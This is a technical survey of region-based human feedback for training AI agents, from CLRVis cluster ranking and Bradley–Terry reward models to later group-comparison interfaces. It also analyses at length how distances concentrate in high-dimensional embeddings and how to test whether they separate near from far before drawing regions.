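# Region-based human oversight in high-dimensional behavior spaces

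## What it means to oversee an agent by regions

In region-based oversight, a person supervises an artificial agent by judging a whole group of similar states or behaviors at once, and the judgment applies to every member of the group. This is meant to save human time. Since 2017, the usual way to teach an agent from human judgment has been to ask about two items at a time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. The average answer took three to five seconds, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The method was practical because the agents learned from feedback on less than 1% of what they did, but each answer still concerned only one pair of clips.

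Today's AI agents can do far more things than a simulated robot can. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build these agents to work in many settings without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures beforehand. But if a thousand situations deserve the same verdict, a person needs to give it only once, as long as the situations have been grouped correctly and the person can see what each group contains.

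CLRVis, short for "cluster rankings with visual assistance", has all the parts of this idea in a system small enough to follow easily. Zhang, Carroll and colleagues built it at UC Berkeley to train simulated robots and described it in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (2022).

### States, behaviors and rewards

One of the robots is Reacher, an arm with two joints that swings in a plane. Its state is a set of numbers that describe it at one moment, including its joint angles, speeds and fingertip position. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats every state of any agent as a point in a space of real numbers. A trajectory is a sequence of states and the actions the agent takes in them, and a policy is the rule that picks an action in each state.

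The behavior space is the set of all things an agent could do, with a measure of how similar any two of them are. Someone who groups behaviors by similarity can get different groups depending on the measure. For example, Reacher can put its fingertip on the same spot with its elbow bent to the left or to the right. These two poses are close together if similarity means fingertip position, but far apart if it means joint angles.

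A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody can write that function down. Metz and colleagues add that a true reward function may not exist where preferences are subjective and perhaps inconsistent. A reward model replaces the function by learning from human judgments to predict how good a state or behavior is.

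### One round of CLRVis

The program starts a round by running the current policy and sampling states that the robot passes through. Zhang and colleagues noticed that training sometimes stalled at a poor policy and suspected that the sampled states were too similar, so they made each episode begin with the current policy and switch to random actions at a random moment. A person can judge only what is in the sample, so any behavior missing from it gets no oversight.

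The program next computes an embedding for each state, which is a list of numbers that a model assigns so that similar items get similar lists. CLRVis combines two embeddings. The first has 512 numbers and comes from a network trained on pictures of the robot to produce similar lists for two crops of the same picture and different lists for crops of different pictures. After the first round, the program appends a second embedding, taken from inside the reward model, so that states the model already scores similarly move closer together.

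The ambient dimension of an embedding is its number of coordinates. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally, and it may be far lower. For example, a picture of Reacher with a fixed target changes only when one of the two joint angles changes, whether the embedding has 512 coordinates or 5,000.

The program makes a map by first cutting the combined list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. It then reduces the 50 numbers to two with t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbors close but distorts longer distances. The person sees 2,000 dots, one per state, and can hover over a dot to see a picture of its state. They use a lasso tool to outline clusters of dots whose states seem about equally good, then type in the clusters' order from worst to best. Each outlined cluster is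 a region, a group of items that will receive one verdict. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking for an average score for each cluster, which people found difficult, and for comparisons between two clusters, which worked less well than ranking several.

Whether a region should be judged as a unit depends on its purity, the share of its members that deserve the verdict given to it. A person's ability to assess purity depends on the region's legibility, which is how well they can tell from the display what its members have in common and where it ends. For example, a cluster of Reacher poses is pure if the fingertip is close to the target in all of them. If the map places a few poses with the fingertip far from the target in the same cluster, the cluster is less pure, and a person who checks a dozen dots may miss them.

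The program converts the ranking into training data for the reward model, trains the policy further against the updated model, and draws the next map from the states the new policy reaches. In the Reacher experiments, a new round came after every 250,000 simulation steps.

### How one ranking becomes 100,000 comparisons

If a person ranks region A above region B, CLRVis records that every state in A is better than every state in B. With $M$ regions of $S$ states each, there are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs of regions and $S^2$ pairs of states across each of them, so one ranking yields

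$$\frac{M(M-1)}{2}\,S^2$$

comparisons. Five regions of 100 states give 10 × 10,000 = 100,000. A person who answered them individually, at three seconds apiece, would need 83 hours.

The reward model learns from the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the outcomes of paired contests into scores. If $\hat r(s)$ is the reward model's score for state $s$, the probability that a judge prefers $s_0$ to $s_1$ is

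$$P(s_0 \succ s_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=\hat r(s_0)-\hat r(s_1).$$

Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues, who applied the formula to clips by adding up the scores within each clip, liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players. Training adjusts the scores so as to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible, which means minimizing

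$$-\sum \big[\,y\log P(s_0\succ s_1)+(1-y)\log\big(1-P(s_0\succ s_1)\big)\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the ranking puts $s_0$ higher and 0 if it puts $s_1$ higher. Nothing in this is special to robots. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats Bradley–Terry as the canonical basis for reward models of language too. There, developers often add a small linear layer to the end of a language model so that it outputs a single score.

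The 100,000 comparisons carry much less information than 100,000 separate answers would. Zhang and colleagues did not expect a speedup of that size, because many of the pairs resemble one another. There are $500!/(100!)^5$, or about $2^{1140}$, ways to sort 500 states into five ordered groups of 100, so at most roughly 1,140 well-chosen yes-or-no answers would determine the entire data set. The person's ranking supplies about seven of those answers, because five regions can be ordered in 120 ways. The rest determine which state belongs in which region, and there the person mostly accepts the embedding's groupings. Most of the gain therefore comes from the embedding, so a mistake in the embedding can affect many comparisons at once.

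### The test

Zhang and colleagues gave three robots new goals, with rewards they could compute but hid from the learning process. Reacher had to bring its fingertip to a fixed dot. HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, had to stand on its head, and Swimmer, a jointed chain in a fluid, had to curl into a horseshoe. The baseline was a version of Christiano and colleagues' method in which the labeler compares two single states at a time. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment with simulated labelers on five random seeds and measured effort in human time.

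| Robot | Numbers in the state | What the reward depends on | Human time to the baseline's best result: baseline | The same: CLRVis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 11 | distance from fingertip to dot | 3,345 s | 1,330 s |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | angle of the body | 12,489 s | 1,800 s |
| Swimmer | 8 | angles of two joints | no long run | no long run |

CLRVis was about 2.5 times as fast as the baseline in Reacher and seven times as fast in HalfCheetah. In Swimmer, both methods learned the task so quickly that a longer run was unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues had expected the baseline to match or overtake CLRVis given enough time, because its labels, unlike the cluster rankings, contained no errors. The baseline came close but stayed slightly behind.

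It is uncertain how far these ratios would carry over to real labelers, because most of the labelers were programs. A real person labeled only Reacher and Swimmer, in three runs each, with results about as good as the simulated ones or better. The simulated labeler grouped the dots on the map and discarded groups that were too small or too varied. It then picked groups spaced evenly by their average true reward and ranked them by that reward, which a real person would not know. Its regions were unusually pure, and it never misordered two of them by average true reward, so the test gives little evidence of how often a person would outline a bad region because it looked good. Its speed was based on a real person's timings over a small number of rounds.

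The baseline had the advantage of a simulated judge that made no mistakes. But it compared single images, at an assumed three seconds each, and Christiano and colleagues had found that short clips take hardly longer to compare and improve the reward model significantly more. CLRVis therefore beat a weakened form of the pairwise method. Single images also limit CLRVis, because one frame can show whether HalfCheetah is upright but not whether it has done a backflip.

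The robots are simple as well. In Gymnasium, a library of simulated environments, a state consists of 8 numbers for the swimmer, 11 for the reacher and 17 for the cheetah, according to the Farama Foundation's *Swimmer*, *Reacher* and *Half Cheetah* pages. The verdicts depended on even fewer quantities, since the reward was a function of one angle for HalfCheetah and two for Swimmer, and the distance from Reacher's fingertip to the dot follows from two joint angles. A flat map can show one or two quantities. Success on these tasks is therefore good evidence that the loop works when the judgment fits on the map, but it is no evidence about judgments that depend on twenty things at once.

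### What followed

CLRVis is an early result, and its closest successor, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), replaced most of its parts. Users of the newer system compare groups of video clips, so they can judge behavior that unfolds over time. The system measures similarity between clips of different lengths with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two sequences until they line up. It replaces the t-SNE map with a tree of clusters drawn as a ring, where clicking a branch selects everything beneath it. Over ten test cases, clusters from the tree had a smaller spread of true reward than clusters found on a t-SNE map.

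They also tried using all possible pairs but stopped because the resulting policies often got stuck in local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves even though better ones exist. Their system samples only as many pairs as the larger group has members, so two groups of 100 clips give 100 comparisons instead of the 10,000 that CLRVis would have recorded.

In simulations on six tasks, Kompatscher and colleagues' method reached a normalized final reward 69% higher than pairwise comparison did. The simulated user again chose groups by their true returns. When the number of comparisons was held equal, the method's advantage was no longer statistically significant, and group comparisons that an algorithm selected without exploration did worse than pairs. So much of the benefit comes from collecting more comparisons in the same time, and some may come from letting the user explore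 and pick informative ones.

In a small study by Kompatscher and colleagues, ten researchers and engineers who use reinforcement learning in their work taught a one-legged robot to hop forward. They spent 21 minutes with each of two interfaces, one for comparing groups of behaviors and one for comparing pairs. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% of those preferences were wrong, against 12.8% for pairs. The policies trained with groups scored higher on average, though ten participants were too few to establish that difference. Participants also rated the group interface harder to use, and some found it more tiring. Because the 86.7% gain came from real users, it is a better guide to the near-term benefit than the count of 100,000 comparisons per ranking. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 behaviors in a round and doubt that their design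 would scale to the behavior of language models.

Interfaces for language models have mostly collected feedback on small sets of answers. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six feedback systems, three for agents in simulated environments and three for language models. Only CLRVis and its successor collect human judgments on groups of similar behaviors. Of the others, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, came closest. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same prompt were so strongly correlated that the developers had to process them together to keep the reward model from overfitting. The CLRVis conversion produces the same kind of redundancy on a much larger scale.

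Other researchers have reduced the number of labels needed without asking anyone to look at a region. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used an algorithm to choose the comparisons that would teach a reward model most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched standard training on 200,000. This tenfold saving in labels can't be compared directly with the hours that CLRVis saves, but it is a demanding standard for region-based methods to meet, and the algorithm needs no map. Zhang and colleagues regard such selection as complementary to their own approach, and Kompatscher and colleagues combined the two by having their interface suggest groups on which several reward models disagreed.

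*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) describes a method closer in spirit to CLRVis. The researchers used up to 500 labeled pairs of responses to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. The probe then labeled as many as 50,000 further pairs, extending human judgments to unseen items according to where those items lay in the activation space. The two kinds of response had distinct centers in that space but mostly overlapped, so a lasso around one kind would have caught much of the other. On one widely used data set, the probe matched the human label for 57% to 62% of pairs. Human annotators of that data set agree with one another about 63% of the time, so the overlap may partly reflect disagreement among people.

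### From joint angles to text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $(10^5)^{100} = 10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. No sample, and no set of regions a person could outline, covers a meaningful fraction of them.

Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish that a model will never produce. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated the branching factor of several models, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. It was between 1.2 and 1.3 on multiple-choice exam questions for large models that had undergone alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. On story writing, one model's branching factor fell from 4.05 before that training to 2.17 after it. Over 100 tokens, a branching factor of 1.23 gives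 about a billion likely responses to a prompt, and a factor of 2.17 gives about $4\times10^{33}$. Both numbers are tiny fractions of $10^{500}$, but people still couldn't read that many responses.

Neither count is a dimension. Reacher, for example, has infinitely many poses, but they vary in only two directions. Region-based oversight of text depends on how many independent directions the embeddings of responses vary in, and on how well those directions line up with the differences people care about. A reply that states the correct dose of a medicine and a reply with the decimal point one place to the right share almost every token. An embedding may well put them side by side, even if the intrinsic dimension is low. They will then land in the same region and receive the same verdict, although one of them is dangerous.

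### Four conditions

CLRVis succeeds to the extent that four conditions hold, and each of them can fail while the others are satisfied.

An embedding can sort states into neighborhoods only if the nearest states are clearly closer than the farthest. The relative contrast of a point is the difference between its farthest and nearest distances, divided by the nearest distance. If the nearest state is at distance 1 and the farthest at 10, the contrast is 9. If they are at 9.5 and 10, it is about 0.05, and a slight change in the embedding could reverse their order. In many kinds of data, the contrast shrinks toward zero as the dimension grows, a tendency called distance concentration. This problem was unlikely to arise in CLRVis, which used pictures of a two-jointed arm.

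The clusters should also reflect real gaps in the data. A clustering algorithm will divide up any data, even data without gaps, and the borders may then move when it is rerun with a different random seed. This condition is less strict when the human only ranks the clusters. On the later Reacher maps, Zhang and colleagues saw reward change gradually from one side to the other, so there was no natural boundary to draw with the lasso, but two slices from distant parts of the gradient can still be ranked correctly wherever their borders run. For a verdict such as "safe to deploy", the exact border matters because it determines which behaviors are approved.

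Even a compact and well-separated cluster may be impure, because purity depends on the question the person is answering. Driving scenes can cluster tightly by weather, for example, but those clusters are useless for judging whether the car stays in its lane. CLRVis therefore mixes the reward model's own representation into the embedding, though this makes the clusters depend on which states that model currently represents as similar. Impurity also affects many comparisons, since with five regions of 100 states each, a single misplaced state enters 400 of them.

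A region must also be legible to the person labeling it. In HalfCheetah, the labeling time for all rounds was 1,800 seconds, which is less than one second per dot even if all of it went to a single map. At that pace, a labeler looks at a fraction of the pictures and labels most members of a region without seeing them. This is tolerable with robot poses, because each picture takes only a glance and a dozen pictures give a fair idea of a cluster. Text takes longer. One hundred responses of 75 words each would fill only one region and take half an hour to read at an ordinary pace. To save time, a person has to judge from a sample or a summary, and the verdict is then only as good as how well what they read represents the rest of the region.

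## Checking that distances separate near from far

Distance concentration makes near and far hard to tell apart. It is a more serious concern for language models than it was for CLRVis, because embeddings of a model's responses often have 768 or 4,096 coordinates. Database researchers studied the problem in the 1990s, when they began searching for similar images and videos stored as long lists of numbers. Their results, and later ones, show that how strongly the coordinates are correlated matters more than how many there are.

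### The concentration theorem

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, consider a query point, such as the embedding of one robot pose, and a fixed number $n$ of data points independent of it. For a small number $\varepsilon$, they call the query unstable if most of the data points are less than $1+\varepsilon$ times as far away as the nearest one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, a query whose nearest neighbor is at distance 10 is unstable if more than half of the data points are closer than 11. A small error in the embedding could then have made any of many other points the nearest.

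Let $D$ be the distance between a random query and a random data point, and let $p$ be any positive power. The relative variance,

$$RV=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D^p)}{\big(E[D^p]\big)^2},$$

compares the spread of the distances with their typical size. Beyer and colleagues proved that if $RV$ goes to zero as the dimension grows, then for every $\varepsilon>0$

$$P\big(D_{\max}\le(1+\varepsilon)\,D_{\min}\big)\to 1,$$

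where $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ are the distances from the query to its nearest and farthest data points. Their ratio converges to one, so the relative contrast, $D_{\max}/D_{\min}-1$, goes to zero.

The proof starts by dividing every $D^p$ by its average, so that the rescaled values have mean 1 and variance $RV$. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far from its mean, the probability that one rescaled value differs from 1 by more than $\delta$ is at most $RV/\delta^2$. The probability that any of the $n$ values does so is at most $n \cdot RV/\delta^2$. Since $n$ is fixed, this bound goes to zero along with $RV$, however small $\delta$ is. So, with probability approaching 1, all the rescaled values lie between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, and the largest divided by the smallest is at most $(1+\delta)/(1-\delta)$, which is close to 1 when $\delta$ is small. Taking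 the $p$-th root shows that the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest is also close to 1. Beyer and colleagues use a limit theorem instead of Chebyshev's inequality for the last steps, but the idea is the same.

The proof does not use geometry, so $D$ can be any non-negative measure of dissimilarity, not just straight-line distance. However, the theorem only describes the limit as dimension grows, so it does not give the dimension at which a particular embedding stops being useful.

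### How quickly contrast disappears

The simplest case gives a sense of the speed. Suppose every coordinate of every vector is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Two vectors then differ in each coordinate by an amount with variance 2, and the square of that difference has mean 2 and variance 8. Over $d$ coordinates, the squared distance has mean $2d$ and variance $8d$, so its relative variance is $8d/(2d)^2=2/d$. Taking the square root halves the relative spread, which gives

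$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of } D}{\text{mean of } D}\approx\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}.$$

This is 0.22 at 10 dimensions, 0.026 at 768 and 0.011 at 4,096.

The standard deviation of the distances stays at about 1, while the mean rises from about 4.5 at 10 dimensions to 39 at 768 and 91 at 4,096. Every added coordinate makes all the distances longer, so the differences between them become small by comparison. Among 2,000 such points, the number on a CLRVis map, the farthest is less than 20% farther from a query than the nearest at 768 dimensions, and less than 10% farther at 4,096. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) derives the same $1/\sqrt d$ decline for other independent coordinates and also finds it in simulations with skewed and sparse data.

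Beyer and colleagues measured the ratio of farthest to nearest distance for 1,000 queries against a million points. When the points were spread evenly along a line, the farthest was around ten million times as far away as the nearest. With 10 independent coordinates the ratio was six orders of magnitude smaller, and with 20 the farthest point was only about four times as far away as the nearest. In a second data set, every coordinate included half of the one before it, so all the coordinates were correlated to some degree. The ratio fell almost exactly as fast. But when the points lay on a flat plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, the ratio behaved as it does for ordinary two-dimensional data, regardless of how many coordinates described the plane.

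Beyer and colleagues also tested about 13,500 images, each described by a color histogram reduced from 256 numbers to 64. For 15% of the queries, at least half of all the images were within three times the distance of the nearest one. They said only that such a search was "perhaps" meaningful. But with 64 independent Gaussian coordinates and the same number of points, practically every query would have half the data within twice the nearest distance, so the histograms clearly had structure that independent coordinates lack.

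Distances can also concentrate too slowly for the theoretical limit to matter. In one of Beyer and colleagues' examples, the coordinates are independent but the $i$-th has variance $1/i$, so later coordinates contribute less and less to the distance. The distances eventually concentrate, but at 768 coordinates the relative variance of the squared distance is still about 0.06, the same as for about 32 coordinates of equal variance.

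### Why correlation matters more than the number of coordinates

Beyer and colleagues showed that if the relative variance of distances goes to zero as dimensions increase, the ratio of farthest to nearest distance converges to one. Ten years later, Durrant and Kabán (2009) proved the converse in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, showing that the ratio converges to one only if the relative variance goes to zero. So if the relative variance stays above zero, distances still separate near from far in any number of dimensions.

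In their proof, Durrant and Kabán take a sample large enough for the mean of $D^p$ to lie between the smallest and largest observed values. Every $D^p$ divided by that mean then lies between $D_{\min}^p/D_{\max}^p$ and $D_{\max}^p/D_{\min}^p$. Both bounds converge to one, so the rescaled distances do too, and they conclude that the variance of the rescaled distances vanishes. They take for granted that rare, enormous distances don't dominate the variance. A few such outliers could keep the relative variance high even if almost all the distances were equal, and they can also mislead someone who measures relative variance on real data.

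Correlation matters because a squared distance is a sum over coordinates. The relative variance of a sum is its variance divided by the square of its mean. With $m$ terms, the variance consists of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, while the squared mean grows like $m^2$. If the coordinates are independent, the covariances are zero, so the variance grows only like $m$ and the relative variance shrinks like $1/m$. If most pairs of coordinates are correlated, the sum of the covariances also grows like $m^2$, so the relative variance doesn't shrink toward zero. It still does in a chain where each coordinate depends on the previous one, because the correlation fades within a few steps. This is why Beyer and colleagues' correlated data behaved like independent data.

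Durrant and Kabán work this out for data that depend on hidden factors. With one factor, coordinate $i$ is

$$x_i=a_i\,y+\delta_i.$$

Here $y$ is a quantity that all the coordinates share, such as the tilt of a robot's body, $a_i$ is how strongly coordinate $i$ responds to it, and $\delta_i$ is independent noise. Let $r$ be the total noise variance divided by the sum of the $a_i^2$, that is, the ratio of noise to signal. If $y$ is a standard normal variable and $r$ settles to a fixed value as coordinates are added, the relative variance of the squared distance converges to

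$$\frac{2}{(1+r)^2}.$$

The limit is 2 with no noise, 0.5 when noise and signal are equal, and 0.02 when there is nine times as much noise as signal. Since $d$ independent coordinates give a relative variance of $2/d$, one factor with noise ratio $r$ gives the same relative variance as $(1+r)^2$ independent coordinates, which is 1, 4 and 100 in these three cases. The last figure stays at 100 even if the embedding has a million coordinates.

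In Durrant and Kabán's simulations with a uniformly distributed factor, estimates from 15,000 points converged to the predicted limits, which range from 0.8 without noise to 0.26 with a noise variance of 1. They then added coordinates that carried only noise. If noise and signal are equal in every coordinate, $r$ is 1. If only a tenth of the coordinates respond to the factor and the rest carry only noise, $r$ is 10 and the limit drops from 0.5 to 0.017. To prevent concentration, the total contribution of the factors has to grow at least as fast as the number of coordinates, so an embedding loses contrast if it gains coordinates without capturing more about the behavior.

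Many factors alone do not cause concentration. Durrant and Kabán simulated up to 1,000 independent factors with random positive coefficients, and the relative variance stayed high. The positive coefficients gave the factors a strong common direction that affected every coordinate. When they made the coefficient vectors perpendicular, the common direction disappeared and the relative variance fell toward zero as they added factors.

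Measurements on image features agree with this account. In *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search*, He, Kumar and Chang (2012) computed contrast, defined as the mean distance divided by the nearest distance, for four collections of 95,000 vectors each. A value of 1 means no contrast.

| Image feature | Coordinates | Directions holding 85% of the variance | Contrast, Euclidean distance | Contrast, Manhattan distance |
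|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local patches (SIFT) | 128 | 40 | 4.23 | 4.78 |
| Whole scenes (GIST) | 384 | 71 | 1.78 | 1.83 |
| Color histograms | 1,382 | 22 | 4.81 | 3.19 |
| Counts of visual "words" | 10,000 | 71 | 1.66 | 1.90 |

The color histograms have over three times as many coordinates as the scene features and much higher contrast. Contrast follows the third column much better than the second. Four data sets are too few to settle the matter, and the histograms are mostly zeros. He and colleagues found that such sparsity raises contrast, but the visual-word counts are just as sparse and have low contrast.

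Durrant and Kabán compared gene-expression data with collections of text, representing each text as a list of word counts. In the gene data set with the most concentrated distances, which had 9,857 measurements per sample, half of the other samples were always within 1.29 times the distance to a sample's nearest neighbor (1.67 times the squared distance). Other researchers had found this data set so hard to classify that they called it "anti-learnable". Distances in the text collections were well spread out, even in one with 13,649 different words. Durrant and Kabán conjecture that this difference in concentration helps explain why text had been easier to work with. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the gene data contained 25 samples and that text collection contained 1,740, and nearest neighbors tend to be closer when there are more points. It does show that distances between texts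 can stay well spread out even with thousands of coordinates.

### What a different distance measure can do

Changing the distance formula can increase contrast, but in He and colleagues' real data the choice of feature made a much larger difference. Euclidean distance squares the differences between coordinates, adds them up and takes the square root. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences. Some researchers recommend Manhattan distance, or powers below one, for high dimensions, and lower powers do give more contrast when coordinates are independent and evenly spread. In the real data, switching from Euclidean to Manhattan distance raised contrast slightly in three collections and cut it by a third in the fourth, the color histograms.

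Peng, Gui and Wu (2024), in *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect*, show that cosine distance, the usual choice for text, also concentrates when coordinates are independent. It depends only on the angle between two vectors, and random vectors centered on zero become nearly perpendicular as the dimension grows. For vectors of equal length, switching between cosine and Euclidean distance doesn't change how neighbors are ranked.

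Peng and colleagues find that adding data also helps only a little. He and colleagues' formula gives a contrast of about 1.10 for 2,000 points with 768 independent Gaussian coordinates, and about 1.15 for a million such points.

Rescaling distances can increase contrast without adding any information. Raising every distance to the tenth power turns a ratio of 1.16 into one above 4, but every point keeps the same neighbors in the same order. A new measure is useful to the extent that it improves that order.

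Ting, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*, prove that smooth similarity functions built on a distance, such as the Gaussian kernel, concentrate when the distance does. They replace these fixed formulas with a measure computed from the data. It repeatedly draws a small random sample of the data, assigns every point to the nearest member of the sample, and counts how often two points get the same assignment. With $t$ repetitions and samples of size $\psi$, the probability that two different points get the same assignment every time is at most $1/\psi^t$, in any dimension. Ting and colleagues also report consistently good results in search and clustering. But this bound guarantees only that points remain distinguishable. The assignments still depend on which sample member is nearest, so if noise determines the nearest neighbor, it will also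 affect this measure.

Outside information can add contrast that the embedding lacks. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) study searches that add a penalty to the distance when two items differ in a known attribute. They prove that a large enough penalty makes an unstable search stable, and confirm this on 10,000 synthetic items. Someone overseeing an agent could use task type as the attribute. This would separate coding tasks from medical questions but leave the distances among medical questions unchanged.

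Lakshman and colleagues also show that contrast can be lost when an item consists of several vectors, such as a text with one vector per token. One way to measure the distance between two such items is to average all the distances between their vectors. Another is to match each vector of the first item with its closest counterpart in the second and add up those distances. When the researchers built items in which every vector came with its exact opposite, averaging canceled out all the differences between items, while matching preserved them. Matching also gave much more contrast on a sample of real search data. A robot's trajectory is also a set of vectors, one per state, so averaging over it could hide a difference at the one moment that matters.

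### Whether low contrast means the neighbors are wrong

Beyer and colleagues took instability as a sign that a search is meaningless. In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022) instead assume that each observed vector is a true vector plus independent noise in every coordinate. They call distances meaningful if the observed neighbors are the true ones.

Take a query and two candidates. Suppose that the first candidate is truly identical to the query and the second is at a true squared distance of $S$. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and no single coordinate dominates, their theorem gives the probability that the first candidate still looks closer as approximately

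$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{S}{\sqrt{12d+8S}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The noise adds about $2d$ to both squared distances, and this cancels when one compares them. What remains is a random fluctuation that grows only like $\sqrt d$.

At $d=10{,}000$ and $S=1{,}000$, the two observed distances are about 141 and 145. The relative contrast is only 2.5%, but the right candidate is closer 99.7% of the time. With $S=100$, it is closer only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

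More generally, the ordering becomes random if $S$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$ and reliable if it grows faster. Relative contrast goes to zero whenever $S$ grows more slowly than $d$. So when $S$ grows faster than $\sqrt d$ but more slowly than $d$, distances concentrate while neighbors become increasingly reliable. Vandaele and colleagues confirmed this with 5,000 random draws of noise for each growth rate they tried.

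The result is also relevant to reducing dimensions before clustering, as CLRVis does. Vandaele and colleagues placed 25 points along a line in up to 10,000 dimensions, added noise, and applied six reduction methods to recover the order of the points. Except for one neural network that was difficult to train, the methods improved with dimension when $S$ grew faster than $\sqrt d$ and deteriorated when it grew more slowly. Reduction therefore didn't recover neighborhoods that noise had already scrambled. More points delayed the deterioration for some methods, including principal component analysis.

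This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, a real search has many candidates. If 2,000 items are all at $S=1{,}000$, an error rate of 0.26% puts about five of them ahead of the true match on average. That is enough to make a search for the single nearest item fail, though a region of a hundred true matches would stay nearly pure. Second, embedding errors are often systematic. If an embedding does not capture the decimal point in a dose, the error affects every coordinate, and adding dimensions will not average it out.

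Vandaele and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are hard to assess in practice, because nobody observes the true vectors. Low contrast is a reason to test the neighbors, but it doesn't by itself show whether they are right.

### Measurements on text

Recent measurements on language models are mixed, but all of them show more contrast between distances than independent coordinates would have. Lakshman and colleagues examined ColBERT, a search model that gives each token its own vector, on five standard document collections. In each collection, they looked for the query vector with the lowest ratio of farthest to nearest distance, and these lowest ratios ranged from 1.91 to 2.59. A million independent Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, the size they give for ColBERT, would typically have a ratio below 1.5 with either Euclidean or cosine distance. However, ColBERT's vectors represent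 tokens, while an overseer would usually group whole responses.

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, come closer to that case. They gave five language models, with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters each, three sets of 50,000 text fragments and recorded each model's internal vector at the end of each fragment. In all five models, there was a gap between zero and the smallest distance between vectors. In Pythia, every distance between fragments of novels was above 15, and only two were below 20. Nielsen and colleagues count this as concentration, but note that the distances were less tightly bunched than those of Gaussian vectors. The gap is also weak evidence of a problem, because random 20-word fragments are rarely near-copies of one another. More worryingly, some fragments were hubs, meaning that they were among the nearest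 neighbors of many others that they did not resemble in meaning.

When the researchers compared the models' vectors for individual vocabulary items, distances concentrated in two models and extended down to zero in the other three. Models of similar size, trained for the same purpose, can differ in whether their distances concentrate, so a result for one embedding does not reliably predict the result for another.

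Nielsen and colleagues also studied the comparison a language model makes between a context and the possible next tokens. They prove that if the distance from a context to a token is one minus the token's probability, distances cannot concentrate unless the model's predictions become uniform. Relative variance alone can be very misleading here. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can't be much above 0.00001, because nearly all tokens are almost equally improbable. Yet a token with a probability of 60% is at distance 0.4 while most of the others are at nearly 1, so the nearest neighbor stands out clearly.

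Another way to test distances is to check whether separately trained models agree on them. *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (2026) compares six pairs of text encoders trained to give matching texts similar vectors and other texts different ones. The two models' distances correlated strongly for items that were close together and less strongly as the distance grew. Two older word embeddings, trained without that objective, agreed much less even at short range.

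Separate models would not agree on which texts are close if noise decided it. This agreement is encouraging for region-based oversight, which depends mostly on short distances. Long distances are less dependable, so an overseer shouldn't rely much on which of two remote regions is closer to a third. Agreement between models also does not prove that they capture what a person cares about, since both may be insensitive to the same detail, such as the position of a decimal point.

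### Testing a sample before drawing regions

Because embeddings differ so much, anyone who plans to judge behavior by regions should first check the distances in a sample of that behavior. The sample should use the same embedding and distance measure as the final regions and contain about as many items, since the nearest distance shrinks as points are added. Exact duplicates should be removed first, because a nearest distance of zero makes the contrast infinite.

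Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the nearest distance with the average one. For several hundred items, the tester can record the distances to the nearest neighbor, the tenth-nearest neighbor and the median item, and then plot the share of items whose median distance is within 1.1, 1.5 or 2 times the nearest distance. The tenth-nearest neighbor is useful because a region needs several nearby items, and a single near-copy can shrink the nearest distance and make the separation look better than it is. The plot also avoids two problems with relative variance, which outliers can raise and many equally distant items can lower.

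A fixed cutoff for these ratios would be arbitrary, but a shuffled copy of the data can serve as a baseline. Shuffling each coordinate separately across the items keeps its values but destroys its correlations with the other coordinates. If the embedding normally scales vectors to equal length, the shuffled vectors need the same scaling. When the real data have no more contrast than the shuffled copy, the coordinates share little structure that a distance could reflect.

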